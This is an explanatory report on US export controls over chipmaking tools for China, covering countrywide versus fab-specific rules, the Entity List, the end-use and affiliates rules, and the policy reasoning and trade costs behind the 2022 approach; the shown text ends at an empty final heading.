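# Fab-specific and countrywide US controls on chipmaking tools for China

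## What are chipmaking tools, and in what ways can their export be controlled?

Chipmaking tools are the machines that turn discs of silicon into computer chips. Official documents call them semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME. American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of them, and China buys more of them than any other country. Since 2018 the US government has steadily tightened the limits on what Chinese chipmakers can buy, mainly through two kinds of control. Countrywide controls block exports of a small set of tools to every buyer in China, while fab-specific controls block a much wider range of tools only to particular Chinese chip factories ("fabs") or companies. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would extend the countrywide controls to many more tools and press allied governments to do the same.

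### What happens in a fab

A fab builds chips in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon that usually measures 300 mm across. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and making it takes hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, an introduction by the Dutch company that dominates one part of the tool business. Each layer goes through roughly the same cycle, which Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, sets out for lay readers:

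- Deposition tools lay a thin film of material on the wafer.
- Lithography machines, also called scanners, project light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating and so print the outline of the circuit.
- Etchers cut that outline into the material underneath, with reactive gases or chemical baths.
- Inspection tools measure the result and look for defects.

Other machines clean the wafer, or fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. Making a single chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which investigated the tool industry in 2025. A fab that lacks one essential type cannot make up for it with more of the others. This gives export controls much of their force, since a government can stop a production line without blocking every machine.

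Lithography gets the most attention because it sets how small the features on a chip can be, which depends heavily on the wavelength of the light. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners focus light with lenses, and the most capable of them, immersion scanners, print through a layer of water. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres (nm), which lenses cannot focus, so they use mirrors. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes how an EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, turning each into a tiny plasma. One scanner contains over 100,000 parts, costs hundreds of millions of dollars and fills three Boeing 747s. ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners.

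Fabs that have EUV scanners use them for a chip's finest layers and print the coarser ones with DUV, so even the best-equipped fab still buys DUV scanners. A fab without EUV can also make some advanced chips with immersion DUV scanners, by splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures.

### Nodes, and why the advanced ones matter

The chip industry sorts its production technology into generations called nodes and names them in nanometres; a smaller number means a more advanced chip. According to the American chipmaker Intel, the number matched the length of certain transistor features for decades, but the industry abandoned that practice many years ago. No particular part of a "7 nm" chip measures 7 nm. *The Node Is Nonsense* gives an earlier example, the new transistor design that Intel introduced at the 22 nm node in 2011, which had gates 26 nm long and fins 8 nm wide.

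US policy separates advanced chips from mature ones by node. Logic chips, which process data, count as advanced at 16/14 nm or below. For DRAM (a computer's working memory), the threshold is about 18 nm. For NAND (the storage in phones and drives), it is a number of stacked layers, which the Select Committee gives as 128 and McGuire as 144. The Select Committee further divides mature logic chips into "foundational" ones, at 40 nm or below, and "legacy" ones, above 40 nm, and it wants controls on the tools for foundational chips too.

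A smaller node packs more transistors into the same space, so a chip does the same computing with less power. This saving is nearly decisive for AI developers, who fill data centres with processors. McGuire, a former White House and State Department official who helped write export controls and argues for wider ones, estimated in November 2025 that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best, and that American firms had far more of them. The case for restricting tools depends on that gap, because Washington can withhold AI chips from China only while China cannot make its own.

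McGuire also names military uses that need a lot of computing, such as autonomous weapons and the simulation of nuclear and hypersonic systems. But weapons in general depend less on advanced nodes than AI does. The Select Committee itself notes that older chips can be more durable and cheaper, and that they will remain ubiquitous in weapons, cars and industrial machinery. A control that covers only 16/14 nm and below may therefore satisfy someone mainly worried about AI, but not someone who wants to limit the supply of chips for ordinary missiles and radios.

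### The five toolmakers

Five companies dominate the market for chipmaking tools. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. ASML has about 83% of the lithography market, where its only notable rivals are Canon and Nikon of Japan, both strongest in older equipment. KLA specialises in inspection and measurement. Lam and Tokyo Electron both sell etching, deposition and cleaning tools, and Applied Materials sells in most segments except lithography.

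The Select Committee estimates that these five companies hold 80–85% of the world market, based on their combined 2024 revenue of $97.5 billion and total equipment sales of $117.1 billion. The revenue figure appears to include maintenance contracts, so their share of machine sales alone may be a little lower, but the market is clearly concentrated. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* reports that the same five led the market again that year. According to the trade association SEMI (2026), world sales in 2025 were $135.1 billion, and buyers in China accounted for $49.3 billion, more than a third.

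Both sides of the policy argument rely on these numbers. So few companies make the tools that three governments acting together could cut off most of the world's supply, but those companies stand to lose a large part of their income because China buys so much. A government acting alone can restrict less than its share of the industry suggests, since a Chinese fab can often buy a Japanese etcher when it cannot get an American one.

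### Four ways to control a tool

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, regulates exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It does this mainly by requiring export licences, though most dual-use exports do not need one. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, its recipient and what the recipient will do with it. BIS can use these factors to restrict a tool in three ways, and its policy on licence requests is a fourth.

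A government can control a tool by type. It adds a technical description to a list, and anyone shipping a matching tool to a given country needs a licence, whoever the buyer is. A control by type is "countrywide" when it applies to all of China. The American list is the Commerce Control List. Much of it follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary body whose 42 members agree on which dual-use goods to control (Khan 2020, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*).

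The US can also control a tool's export based on who is buying it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of organisations that it says are "reasonably believed to be involved" in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Exporters need a licence to supply these organisations, often for every item under US jurisdiction, even ordinary ones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) calls this approach "actor-based" and identifies it as the first Trump administration's main one.

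Use-based control depends on what the recipient does with the tool. Since 2022, the US export regulations have included a section of this kind for chipmaking, which requires a licence for tools bound for advanced chip production. Controls on buyers and controls on uses can both apply to goods that could otherwise be exported freely, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*. The term "fab-specific" covers both kinds of control because each depends on which fab receives the tool.

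To see how fab-specific and countrywide controls differ, suppose an American company sells an etcher that works equally well for mature and advanced chips, and two Chinese fabs with separate owners want to buy it. Harbour makes 28 nm chips for cars, and Summit makes 7 nm chips for AI.

| Rule on the etcher | Harbour (28 nm) | Summit (7 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| By type, for all of China | Licence needed | Licence needed |
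| By buyer, with Summit's owner on the Entity List | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| By use, for production at 16/14 nm or below | No licence needed while it makes only mature chips | Licence needed |

On the day of the sale, the controls by buyer and by use give the same result, but their effects can differ later. If Summit's owner sets up a new company under a new name, a control by buyer may not reach it until officials notice and add it to the list. A control by use covers the new company at once, but US law generally makes the exporter's liability depend on whether it knows what the new fab will make. If Harbour secretly moves its etcher to Summit, it breaks the rules, because US controls extend to transfers within China, but the machine is already in the country and American officials have to discover the move. A strictly enforced countrywide control keeps the etcher out of China.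 However, it also prevents Harbour from buying the etcher for car chips, and the American company loses a sale that the US government had no objection to.

When a tool such as an etcher needs an export licence, whether it ships depends on the policy for reviewing licence applications. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application and may approve most of them. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Khan found that in 2020 officials mostly approved applications under the countrywide requirements, while many listings of individual companies came with a presumption of denial. At that time, a countrywide control was therefore often weaker than a company listing.

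Two Chinese chipmakers show how much the licensing policy can matter. BIS put Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker, on the Entity List in 2018 with a presumption of denial, after allegations that it had stolen trade secrets from the American firm Micron. The company had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing equipment. Khan recounts that staff from Applied Materials left on the day of the listing, and engineers from KLA, Lam and ASML soon followed. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. In 2020 BIS put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the list with a permissive policy, and the Select Committee found that BIS then granted licences for tools. SMIC stayed in business and remained a large customer of the toolmakers.

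### EUV scanners and everything else

American policy combines all four methods, and EUV scanners are among the most strictly controlled tools. No fab in China has officially received one. The United States had EUV scanners on its own control list for China by 2020, but the machines come from the Netherlands, so it was the Dutch government that decided whether they could be exported to China.

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer, by most accounts SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, a January 2020 report that relies largely on unnamed officials, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules let them do so if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, but an audit found that they did not. US officials then tried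 to persuade the Dutch in at least four rounds of talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019, and when Rutte visited the White House in July, he received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government did not renew it, and ASML did not ship the $150 million machine.

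This was a licensing decision about one shipment, and the Dutch government declined to explain it. It became a countrywide ban in practice because the government has granted no licence since. ASML has continued to sell China its older scanners.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders of concerns that an EUV machine might have reached China despite the ban. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any component specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). No public evidence contradicts the company. An EUV scanner weighs 180 tons and is about the size of a school bus, so it is relatively easy to track. In December 2025 Reuters had reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built its own EUV prototype.

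Most other tools are not banned countrywide. The Select Committee counted just over three dozen types of tool and component under US countrywide controls in 2025, chosen because they are needed only for advanced production. Node-agnostic tools, which like the hypothetical etcher serve both advanced and mature production, could still be sold to much of China but not to its advanced fabs. Older immersion scanners are treated similarly. Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export two of these models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i (ASML, *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement*, 2024). On paper that is a control by type, but in 2025 the Select Committee still described such scanners as banned only from specific Chinese companies, and found that ASML had sold most of its immersion systems to China in 2024.

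## Which tools did the US bar from all of China, and which only from certain fabs?

BIS developed its short countrywide list and its fab-specific rules for most other tools in stages. It began with controls on single companies, drew up the countrywide list in 2022, and applied only fab-specific rules to nearly all the tools it added in December 2024.

### Two companies, 2018 and 2020

Fujian Jinhua's 2018 listing covered every item under US jurisdiction but applied only to that company, so other Chinese memory makers could still buy the same machines.

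BIS wrote SMIC's December 2020 listing more leniently. American suppliers needed a licence to sell SMIC anything, but BIS presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below and reviewed other applications case by case. An EUV scanner meets that description, but an etcher that works as well at 28 nm as at 7 nm does not, because SMIC can also use it to make older chips. The 10 nm threshold also left SMIC's existing 14 nm process outside the presumption of denial.

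Some leading Chinese chipmakers stayed off the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which leads China's efforts to make the stacked memory AI processors need, was still unlisted and could buy American tools.

### October 2022: a countrywide list for advanced chipmaking

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended US controls beyond named companies. It required exporters to get a licence to send a set of tools essential to advanced chips to anyone in China. BIS listed these tools under a new code, 3B090. Codes beginning with 3B in US export regulations cover equipment for making and testing electronics. In January 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to Macau, in case buyers there passed the tools on to the mainland.

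For all other tools, the 2022 controls depended on where the tool was going. A new section of the Export Administration Regulations, 744.23, required a licence for any US item bound for a fab that made advanced chips. BIS also amended section 744.6 to restrict what Americans could do for such a fab, even with foreign goods.

Several of the 43 public comments BIS received on the rule disputed what belonged on the countrywide list. One entry in 3B090 covered machines that deposit a cobalt layer no more than 10 nm thick on a chip's metal wiring. A commenter pointed out that fabs had used such machines for over a decade to make mature chips, for example at 65 nm. BIS (2023) agreed and dropped the entry. Another entry covered machines that fill tiny gaps with cobalt or tungsten. A commenter said fabs had used the tungsten kind at 90 nm and above for more than twenty years, and BIS responded by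 describing the process more narrowly. BIS turned down a similar request about another deposition entry, so use in mature chips was a reason to remove a tool from the list but did not guarantee its removal.

### October 2023: more tools and a definition

In October 2023 BIS abolished 3B090, moved its remaining tools into the existing codes 3B001 and 3B002, and added some new tools to those codes. It also extended the licence requirement to other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) gives their number as 21, excluding China and Macau.

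Most tools stayed off the countrywide list, including the more general production and testing equipment under codes 3B991 and 3B992. A commenter asked BIS to exempt this equipment from part of section 744.23 because fabs also use it to make mature chips. BIS replied that these tools "remain uncontrolled to China generally". Exporters needed a licence only for particular uses, such as production at an advanced fab, and could ship without one if they knew that a fab made only mature chips.

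The rule also gave the regulations a single definition of an advanced chip, which BIS has since revised. BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, as in force in August 2026, keeps the 16/14 nm threshold for logic chips but also counts any logic chip with non-planar transistors (raised above the silicon surface instead of flat) as advanced. It sets the threshold for NAND chips at 128 layers. A DRAM chip is advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, it holds more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or it has more than 3,000 vertical connections through each die.

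### December 2024: new codes for node-agnostic tools

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought many more tools under specific control, but hardly any of them countrywide. It added one entry in 3B001, for a type of etcher, nine in a new code, 3B993, and the whole of a second new code, 3B994. The new codes are for node-agnostic tools. The countrywide licence requirement covers only entries in 3B001 and 3B002, so it doesn't apply to either new code. BIS even moved the entry for older immersion scanners out of 3B001 and into 3B993, where the countrywide requirement doesn't apply.

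For an American-made tool, the new codes changed less than one might expect. Exporters already needed a licence to send any US item to a fab that they knew to be advanced, and usually to a listed company as well. The codes matter more in three other situations:

- They help to define which foreign-made tools need a US licence when the buyer is one of the most restricted Chinese chipmakers.
- They add to the kinds of tool that Chinese toolmakers cannot build with controlled American parts unless the supplier has a licence.
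- They mark tools that a listed fab cannot get under a new exception for mature production.

That exception, called Restricted Fabrication Facility, is for fabs that are on the Entity List but do not make advanced chips. It lets them buy older equipment without a licence. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping a tool, report its installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the fab is not using it for advanced chips. If the fab switches to advanced production, the seller must tell BIS within one business day of learning of it. Only one listed entity qualified when the exception began.

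On the same day, BIS added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List, by the Congressional Research Service's count. It gave the most restricted chipmakers a Footnote 5 designation, which extends US control to many foreign-made tools sold to them. The listings partly met a request from exporters, who had asked BIS to name the advanced fabs so that each company did not have to investigate every customer itself. They complained that two suppliers could study the same Chinese fab and reach different conclusions, which gave the less cautious one the sale. BIS said it generally shared the preference for a list, but warned that the list would never be complete and that exporters would still have to make their own checks.

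BIS also changed its test for advanced DRAM from an 18 nm half-pitch, a measure of how closely the circuit lines lie together, to cell size and storage density. BIS had found that a manufacturer could store much more in the same area without crossing the 18 nm threshold, by using more compact cells or stacking chips. The Congressional Research Service also mentions reports that CXMT had recalculated its chips' features to stay outside the 2022 controls. BIS has since changed both new limits to cover more chips.

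This structure was still in place in late 2026. BIS's latest chip rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals mainly with chip design and remote access to AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no changes to the tool controls.

### Four checks on one order

An American toolmaker with an order from China must check four sets of rules, any of which can require a licence.

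An exporter can first check the countrywide list. If the tool matches one of the restricted entries in 3B001 or 3B002, the exporter needs a licence whoever the buyer is. This is not always a ban, because BIS reviews some applications case by case if section 744.23 does not apply to the buyer. But a mature fab has little reason to order a tool designed for advanced chips, and since December 2024 BIS has told exporters to treat such an order as a sign that the fab makes advanced chips or intends to.

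If the tool is not on the countrywide list, the company checks the end-use rule. The current text, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, covers "any items subject to the EAR" that the exporter knows will be used in chip production at an advanced fab in China, including goods too ordinary to appear on any control list. BIS presumes denial if the fab's owner is headquartered in China. It may review an application case by case if a foreign product does the same job and does not need a US licence, because refusing the American product would mostly give the sale to a competitor.

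Foreign-owned fabs in China get easier treatment. BIS presumes it will approve licence applications for a fab if the owner is headquartered in the United States or a close partner country and no Chinese company holds a majority. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix also had a standing authorisation that let their Chinese plants receive certain items without individual licences. BIS withdrew it in September 2025, effective at the end of that year.

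Section 744.23 also covers sales to Chinese toolmakers, whatever node their tools are for. An exporter needs a licence for any item on the Commerce Control List that will help to develop or produce chipmaking tools in China. The 2022 version also covered unlisted goods, until BIS accepted that this was too broad. But BIS refused to exempt tools for mature chips, arguing that a domestic Chinese tool industry would erode the controls on fabs.

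US controls may also restrict what a toolmaker's staff can do. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) explains section 744.6, which applies to "US persons": citizens, permanent residents, certain refugees, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Without a licence, they may not authorise or make deliveries of foreign goods for chip production at an advanced Chinese fab, or service such goods there. Clerical work such as preparing invoices is not restricted. For the types of tool on the countrywide list, the restriction on deliveries applies whatever the fab makes, but the restriction on servicing applies only at advanced fabs. Since 2023, BIS has exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in partner countries, so that those companies have no reason to avoid hiring them.

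The last control is the Entity List, which can cover even the tools for a listed company's mature production lines. For Footnote 5 chipmakers, the listing already covers the same purchases as the advanced-fab part of the end-use rule, so it replaces that part.

### What an exporter must know

Most of the fab-specific rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of where an item is going or what the buyer will do with it. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials can infer such awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so a toolmaker cannot protect itself by declining to ask what a fab makes.

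The rule is stricter for chipmaking tools and materials than for ordinary goods such as office furniture. If a company knows that its etcher will make chips at a Chinese fab but cannot find out whether any of those chips are advanced, it needs a licence, just as it would for a fab it knew to be advanced. The same doubt would not create a licence requirement for ordinary goods under this rule.

BIS expects exporters to use public information, market data, the tool's capabilities and the buyer's statements about its use. It also publishes "red flags" that an exporter must resolve before making a sale. BIS added eight in December 2024, including an order from a distributor that has no factory, a new customer whose managers also work for a company on the Entity List, and a request for equipment originally designed for a customer that is now on the Entity List. An exporter that is still unsure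 can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. BIS can also notify an exporter that sales to a certain buyer need a licence.

Even so, the standard protects an exporter who makes reasonable checks and is deceived. The Congressional Research Service counts this among the gaps in the controls, because it limits companies' liability for what happens to their products. The test also depends on what the exporter knew when it shipped the tool. If a Chinese fab later uses the tool for advanced chips or passes it to another fab, the original sale does not become illegal, but the change of use or user can itself be a violation. Moving a tool from a warehouse to the fab that ordered it is not such a change.

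### What counts as one fab

The end-use rule applies to a "facility" where advanced production takes place. The regulations define a facility as a building or outdoor area used for a particular purpose, so the rule applies to individual buildings rather than to whole companies or sites.

If one building on a campus makes 14 nm chips and another makes 28 nm chips, BIS treats them as separate facilities, even if they share an address and an owner. Under the end-use rule, a supplier doesn't need a licence to ship to the 28 nm building, but it must take care that its tool is only for that building. If both production lines are in the same building, the rule covers everything shipped there for chip production.

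Chipmakers can, however, connect buildings and move wafers between them. Under BIS guidance from December 2024, exporters should presume that advanced production occurs in every building physically connected in a way that allows this. A supplier then needs the same licences for a 28 nm building as for the 14 nm building connected to it, unless it can show that no advanced production takes place in the 28 nm building. BIS wants suppliers to settle the question by requesting an advisory opinion.

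BIS says research fabs can count as facilities even if they do not manufacture in volume. Plants that only test and package finished chips generally do not count, because their work does not change a chip's node. BIS gave no general answer about sites that make only prototypes, and invited the company that had asked to send details.

### The affiliates rule

Whether Section 744.23 applies depends on the building where a tool will be used, while the Entity List restricts sales to specific legal entities. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that a listing normally covers the organisation BIS names and any part that is not legally distinct from it, such as a branch. A legally separate subsidiary is not covered until BIS adds it to the list.

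On 29 September 2025 BIS issued a rule to change this. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed ones, directly or through other companies (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The rule added together the holdings of different listed owners, so a fab owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would need the same licences as a listed company, although neither owner controlled it alone.

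The rule was in force for only about six weeks before the United States suspended it on 10 November 2025. President Trump and President Xi had met in Busan, South Korea, that autumn, and the two governments agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended the rare earth export controls it had announced on 9 October, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

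The suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026, but at the last moment BIS extended it until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). As of December 2026, the rule is therefore not in force, but it will return in January unless the government acts again.

For chipmaking tools, the suspension matters most when a listed company has a subsidiary that makes mature chips, because suppliers to a subsidiary that makes advanced chips need a licence under the end-use rule anyway. The affiliates rule would not cover a business that its listed owner has sold. For example, Huawei sold its Honor business to a government consortium in 2020. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS did not list Honor, which could then resume partnerships with American suppliers.

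### One tool, three buyers

Suppose an American company sells an etcher, classified under code 3B991, that works for both mature and advanced chips. Three Chinese-owned fabs order it in December 2026.

| Buyer | Does the seller need a licence? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced fab on the Entity List, with Footnote 5 | Yes, because of the listing | As its entry on the list provides, which can be a presumption of denial or case-by-case review |
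| Unlisted fab that the seller knows makes 14 nm chips | Yes, because of the end-use rule | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review if an uncontrolled foreign tool does the same job |
| Unlisted fab that the seller knows makes only 28 nm chips with flat transistors | No | No application |

Whether the seller needs a licence to supply the 28 nm fab depends on facts it may find hard to establish. It needs one if it cannot tell whether the fab also makes 14 nm chips, or if a wafer passage connects the fab to a 14 nm building and it cannot show that the work is separate. If a listed company owns 60% of the fab through a separate subsidiary, the seller can ship the etcher without a licence in December 2026, but it will probably need one if the affiliates rule comes back into force in January.

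## Why did Washington choose fab-specific controls in 2022?

The October 2022 rules still let mature fabs in China buy most chipmaking tools. The Biden administration defended this restraint with the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. But three weeks before the rules came out, it had adopted a more ambitious aim that narrow controls did not suit well.

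### Where "small yard, high fence" came from

The idea behind fab-specific controls goes back to an attempt to simplify US export controls. In April 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed a system in which "higher walls are placed around fewer, more critical items" (quoted in Space Foundation, *Gates Announces Export Reform*, 2010). A month earlier, President Obama had said he wanted to concentrate enforcement on the most critical technologies while helping American industries compete (Arms Control Association, *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul*).

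Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, two think-tank researchers, applied the idea to China in *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage* (2018). They credited Gates with the phrase "small yard, high fence" and took it to mean choosing a few technologies and protecting them aggressively. The first Trump administration was then considering ways to separate the American and Chinese technology industries. Laskai and Sacks thought this would backfire because chipmakers and their suppliers, including Applied Materials, relied on business in China to keep innovating.

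Sacks repeated the advice to a House committee in May 2019 and suggested three conditions for what belongs in the yard. A technology should face tighter control if it is essential to military systems, not just useful, if few experts outside the United States and like-minded countries understand it, and if only countries with similar controls develop it. Advanced chipmaking tools come close to meeting the last two conditions. It is harder to argue that an etching tool that works for both older and advanced chips is essential to military systems.

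Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, turned the phrase into government policy. On 12 October 2022, five days after BIS released the chip rules, he noted that think tanks and universities had cited the concept for years and added, "We are now implementing it" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He called the rules "carefully tailored" and linked the technologies they covered to hypersonic missiles, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance.

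### A larger aim

Sullivan had announced the new aim on 16 September, in his *Remarks* (2022) to a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also said that year's restrictions on Russia had forced the country to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He took this as evidence that export controls could not only keep technology from an adversary but also impose costs on it and, over time, weaken its forces.

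Under the sliding scale, officials could let China buy older tools whenever the leading fabs moved to a new node, because the gap stayed the same. The new aim was to make the gap as large as possible, which meant stopping Chinese fabs from advancing at all. Those fabs rely partly on node-agnostic tools, so the new aim, taken to its limit, would mean denying China all such tools. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the October rules the most expansive export control action in decades and linked them to Sullivan's speech. Yet for most tools, BIS still based its restrictions on which fab was buying.

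BIS treated AI chips differently from chipmaking tools, barring high-end chips from all of China in October 2022. Washington had previously tried to keep American processors from China's military while selling them to civilian buyers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes how shell companies defeated that attempt. A Chinese military university went on building world-leading supercomputers with banned Intel chips.

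One commenter warned BIS that the same thing could happen with tools. Chinese chipmakers might resell all or part of a production line to a company that makes military products, and the US government would struggle to control a machine after it arrived. In its October 2023 rule, BIS acknowledged the concern but replied that such transfers already needed permission, that toolmakers typically had staff on site, and that the import certificates China issues for some licensed goods helped officials detect diversion. A large machine that depends on visits from its maker's engineers is harder to resell unnoticed than a box of processors. That may be why BIS expected fab-specific rules to work for tools after similar rules had failed for chips.

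### Limiting the harm to trade

The same 2023 rule contains BIS's fullest defence of its approach. BIS said it had used a "scalpel" and sought "the narrowest possible restrictions of sensitive technologies" that would hold back China's military modernisation without unduly interfering with trade. Many of the companies and trade groups that commented thought the rules were already too broad, and some argued that the existing Wassenaar controls were enough. BIS disagreed because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, which deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military work. That blurring is a good reason to control civilian technology, but it also weakens the case for sorting Chinese fabs into acceptable and unacceptable customers.

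The law also favoured restraint. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the government is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and to seek other countries' cooperation. Neither provision rules out a broad ban, but commenters cited both in objecting to the 2022 rules.

BIS also wanted to protect the supply of mature chips. It said it recognised China's role in the world's electronics industry and did not seek to disrupt existing supply chains. Commenters warned that the rules would cut American suppliers of raw materials and other basic goods out of much of that industry. BIS answered that such goods generally needed no licence if they were only for mature chips.

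The fab-specific controls still caused some disruption. One company told BIS that its engineers had been advised to stop work because it could no longer send China parts and software for machines that grow silicon crystals. BIS granted temporary authorisations to some companies and said it regretted that others had paused activities the rules did not restrict. If narrow rules had these effects, a ban on all tools would have done far more damage to mature chipmaking.

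### What the toolmakers stood to lose

American companies also pressed for narrow controls to protect their revenue. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS for "narrowly tailored" controls that allies would also adopt. It said that only pharmaceuticals and biotechnology spent a larger share of sales on research than the chip industry in the United States. US chip companies earned 36% of their revenue from China in 2021. The association argued that if only American companies had to give up those sales, foreign rivals would earn the money, spend it on research and supply China with much the same technology.

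The association added that some foreign companies would avoid American parts even where no control applied, because the rules were so complex. It thought this could cost American suppliers more than the rules themselves.

The research firm Rhodium Group estimated the direct losses in October 2022. It counted fabs at 22 nm or below, a wider group than the rules covered, because a fab at that level would need non-planar transistors to upgrade and might then face restrictions. Rhodium Group's *Summary of Tech Controls* gives the results of two methods:

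| Basis of the estimate | Sales lost if controls hit only Chinese-owned fabs | Sales lost if controls hit all fabs in China |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs' share of China's chipmaking capacity | $1.4 billion a year | $5.2 billion a year |
| Fabs' expected spending on tools | $2.8 billion in 2023 | $4.7 billion in 2023 |

The capacity method takes the China revenue of four American companies (Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and the test-equipment maker Teradyne) and assumes they would lose a share equal to the affected fabs' share of Chinese capacity. The spending method multiplies forecasts of the fabs' tool purchases by American companies' market share. It gives a higher figure for Chinese-owned fabs because those at 22 nm or below had 8.8% of China's capacity in 2022 but a forecast 24% of its tool spending. Their share of spending was larger because they were expanding quickly and advanced tools cost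 more.

BIS treated foreign-owned fabs more leniently, so the estimates for Chinese-owned fabs are probably the better guide to what companies expected to lose. Even these may be too high, because Rhodium did not account for toolmakers selling the same machines elsewhere, and most toolmakers had order backlogs of more than a year.

A ban on all tools would have cost the four companies much more. They earned $16.2 billion a year in China, about 30% of their worldwide revenue and three times Rhodium's highest estimate. Some of that came from other products, but most would have been at risk.

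Sales to China rose under the controls. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA sold China more than $20 billion of tools in 2024, according to McGuire, compared with total China revenue of about $15.6 billion in the annual reports that Rhodium Group used. Rhodium's *Slaying Self-Reliance* (2024) attributes the foreign toolmakers' record years partly to China's expansion of mature production and partly to fabs that used loopholes to stockpile advanced equipment. The rise in sales shows that narrow controls preserved the toolmakers' business in China, partly by letting through some of the tools the policy was supposed to stop. The 2022 estimates could still be right, because they compared sales with what companies would have earned without controls.

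### Winning Dutch and Japanese consent

The United States imposed the October 2022 rules alone. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that they would become "both ineffective and counterproductive" unless allies soon adopted similar ones. McGuire agrees that allied controls were critical. The administration later persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to impose their own controls.

Allies could agree more easily to a short list of countrywide controls. One commenter told BIS that allies were very unlikely ever to restrict work on the general-purpose equipment under codes 3B991 and 3B992, and BIS replied only that it gave priority to coordinating with other governments. According to McGuire, the allies' countrywide controls came to match the American ones. However, the allies did not copy the US ban on sending any tool to an advanced fab, and they largely left their companies free to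 service machines there. The need for allied consent therefore explains why the countrywide list was short, but not why Washington relied on fab-specific rules for everything else, since allies were less willing to adopt those rules.

The allies also consented partly because of US pressure. Rhodium reports that in October 2023 BIS claimed authority over certain foreign lithography machines with any American content at all, to push the Netherlands into wider controls on DUV scanners.

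### The ban that Washington did not choose

McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that the Biden administration could have banned exports to China of any tool containing any US technology. The ban would in effect have covered every toolmaker in the world, because every tool contains advanced chips, which no one can make without American technology. Instead, the administration and its allies took what he calls a "relatively targeted, but multi-layered" approach.

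McGuire, a former official, is well placed to know what was possible, but he also advocates wider controls, which gives him a reason to stress that officials had a choice. His account is convincing on the legal and technical points. It is less clear that the Dutch and Japanese governments would have accepted such a ban, and Washington was reluctant to test whether they would. Even in December 2024, when BIS extended its rules to many foreign-made tools, it exempted those from the Netherlands and Japan and kept urging both governments to tighten their own controls.

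### Principle or compromise?

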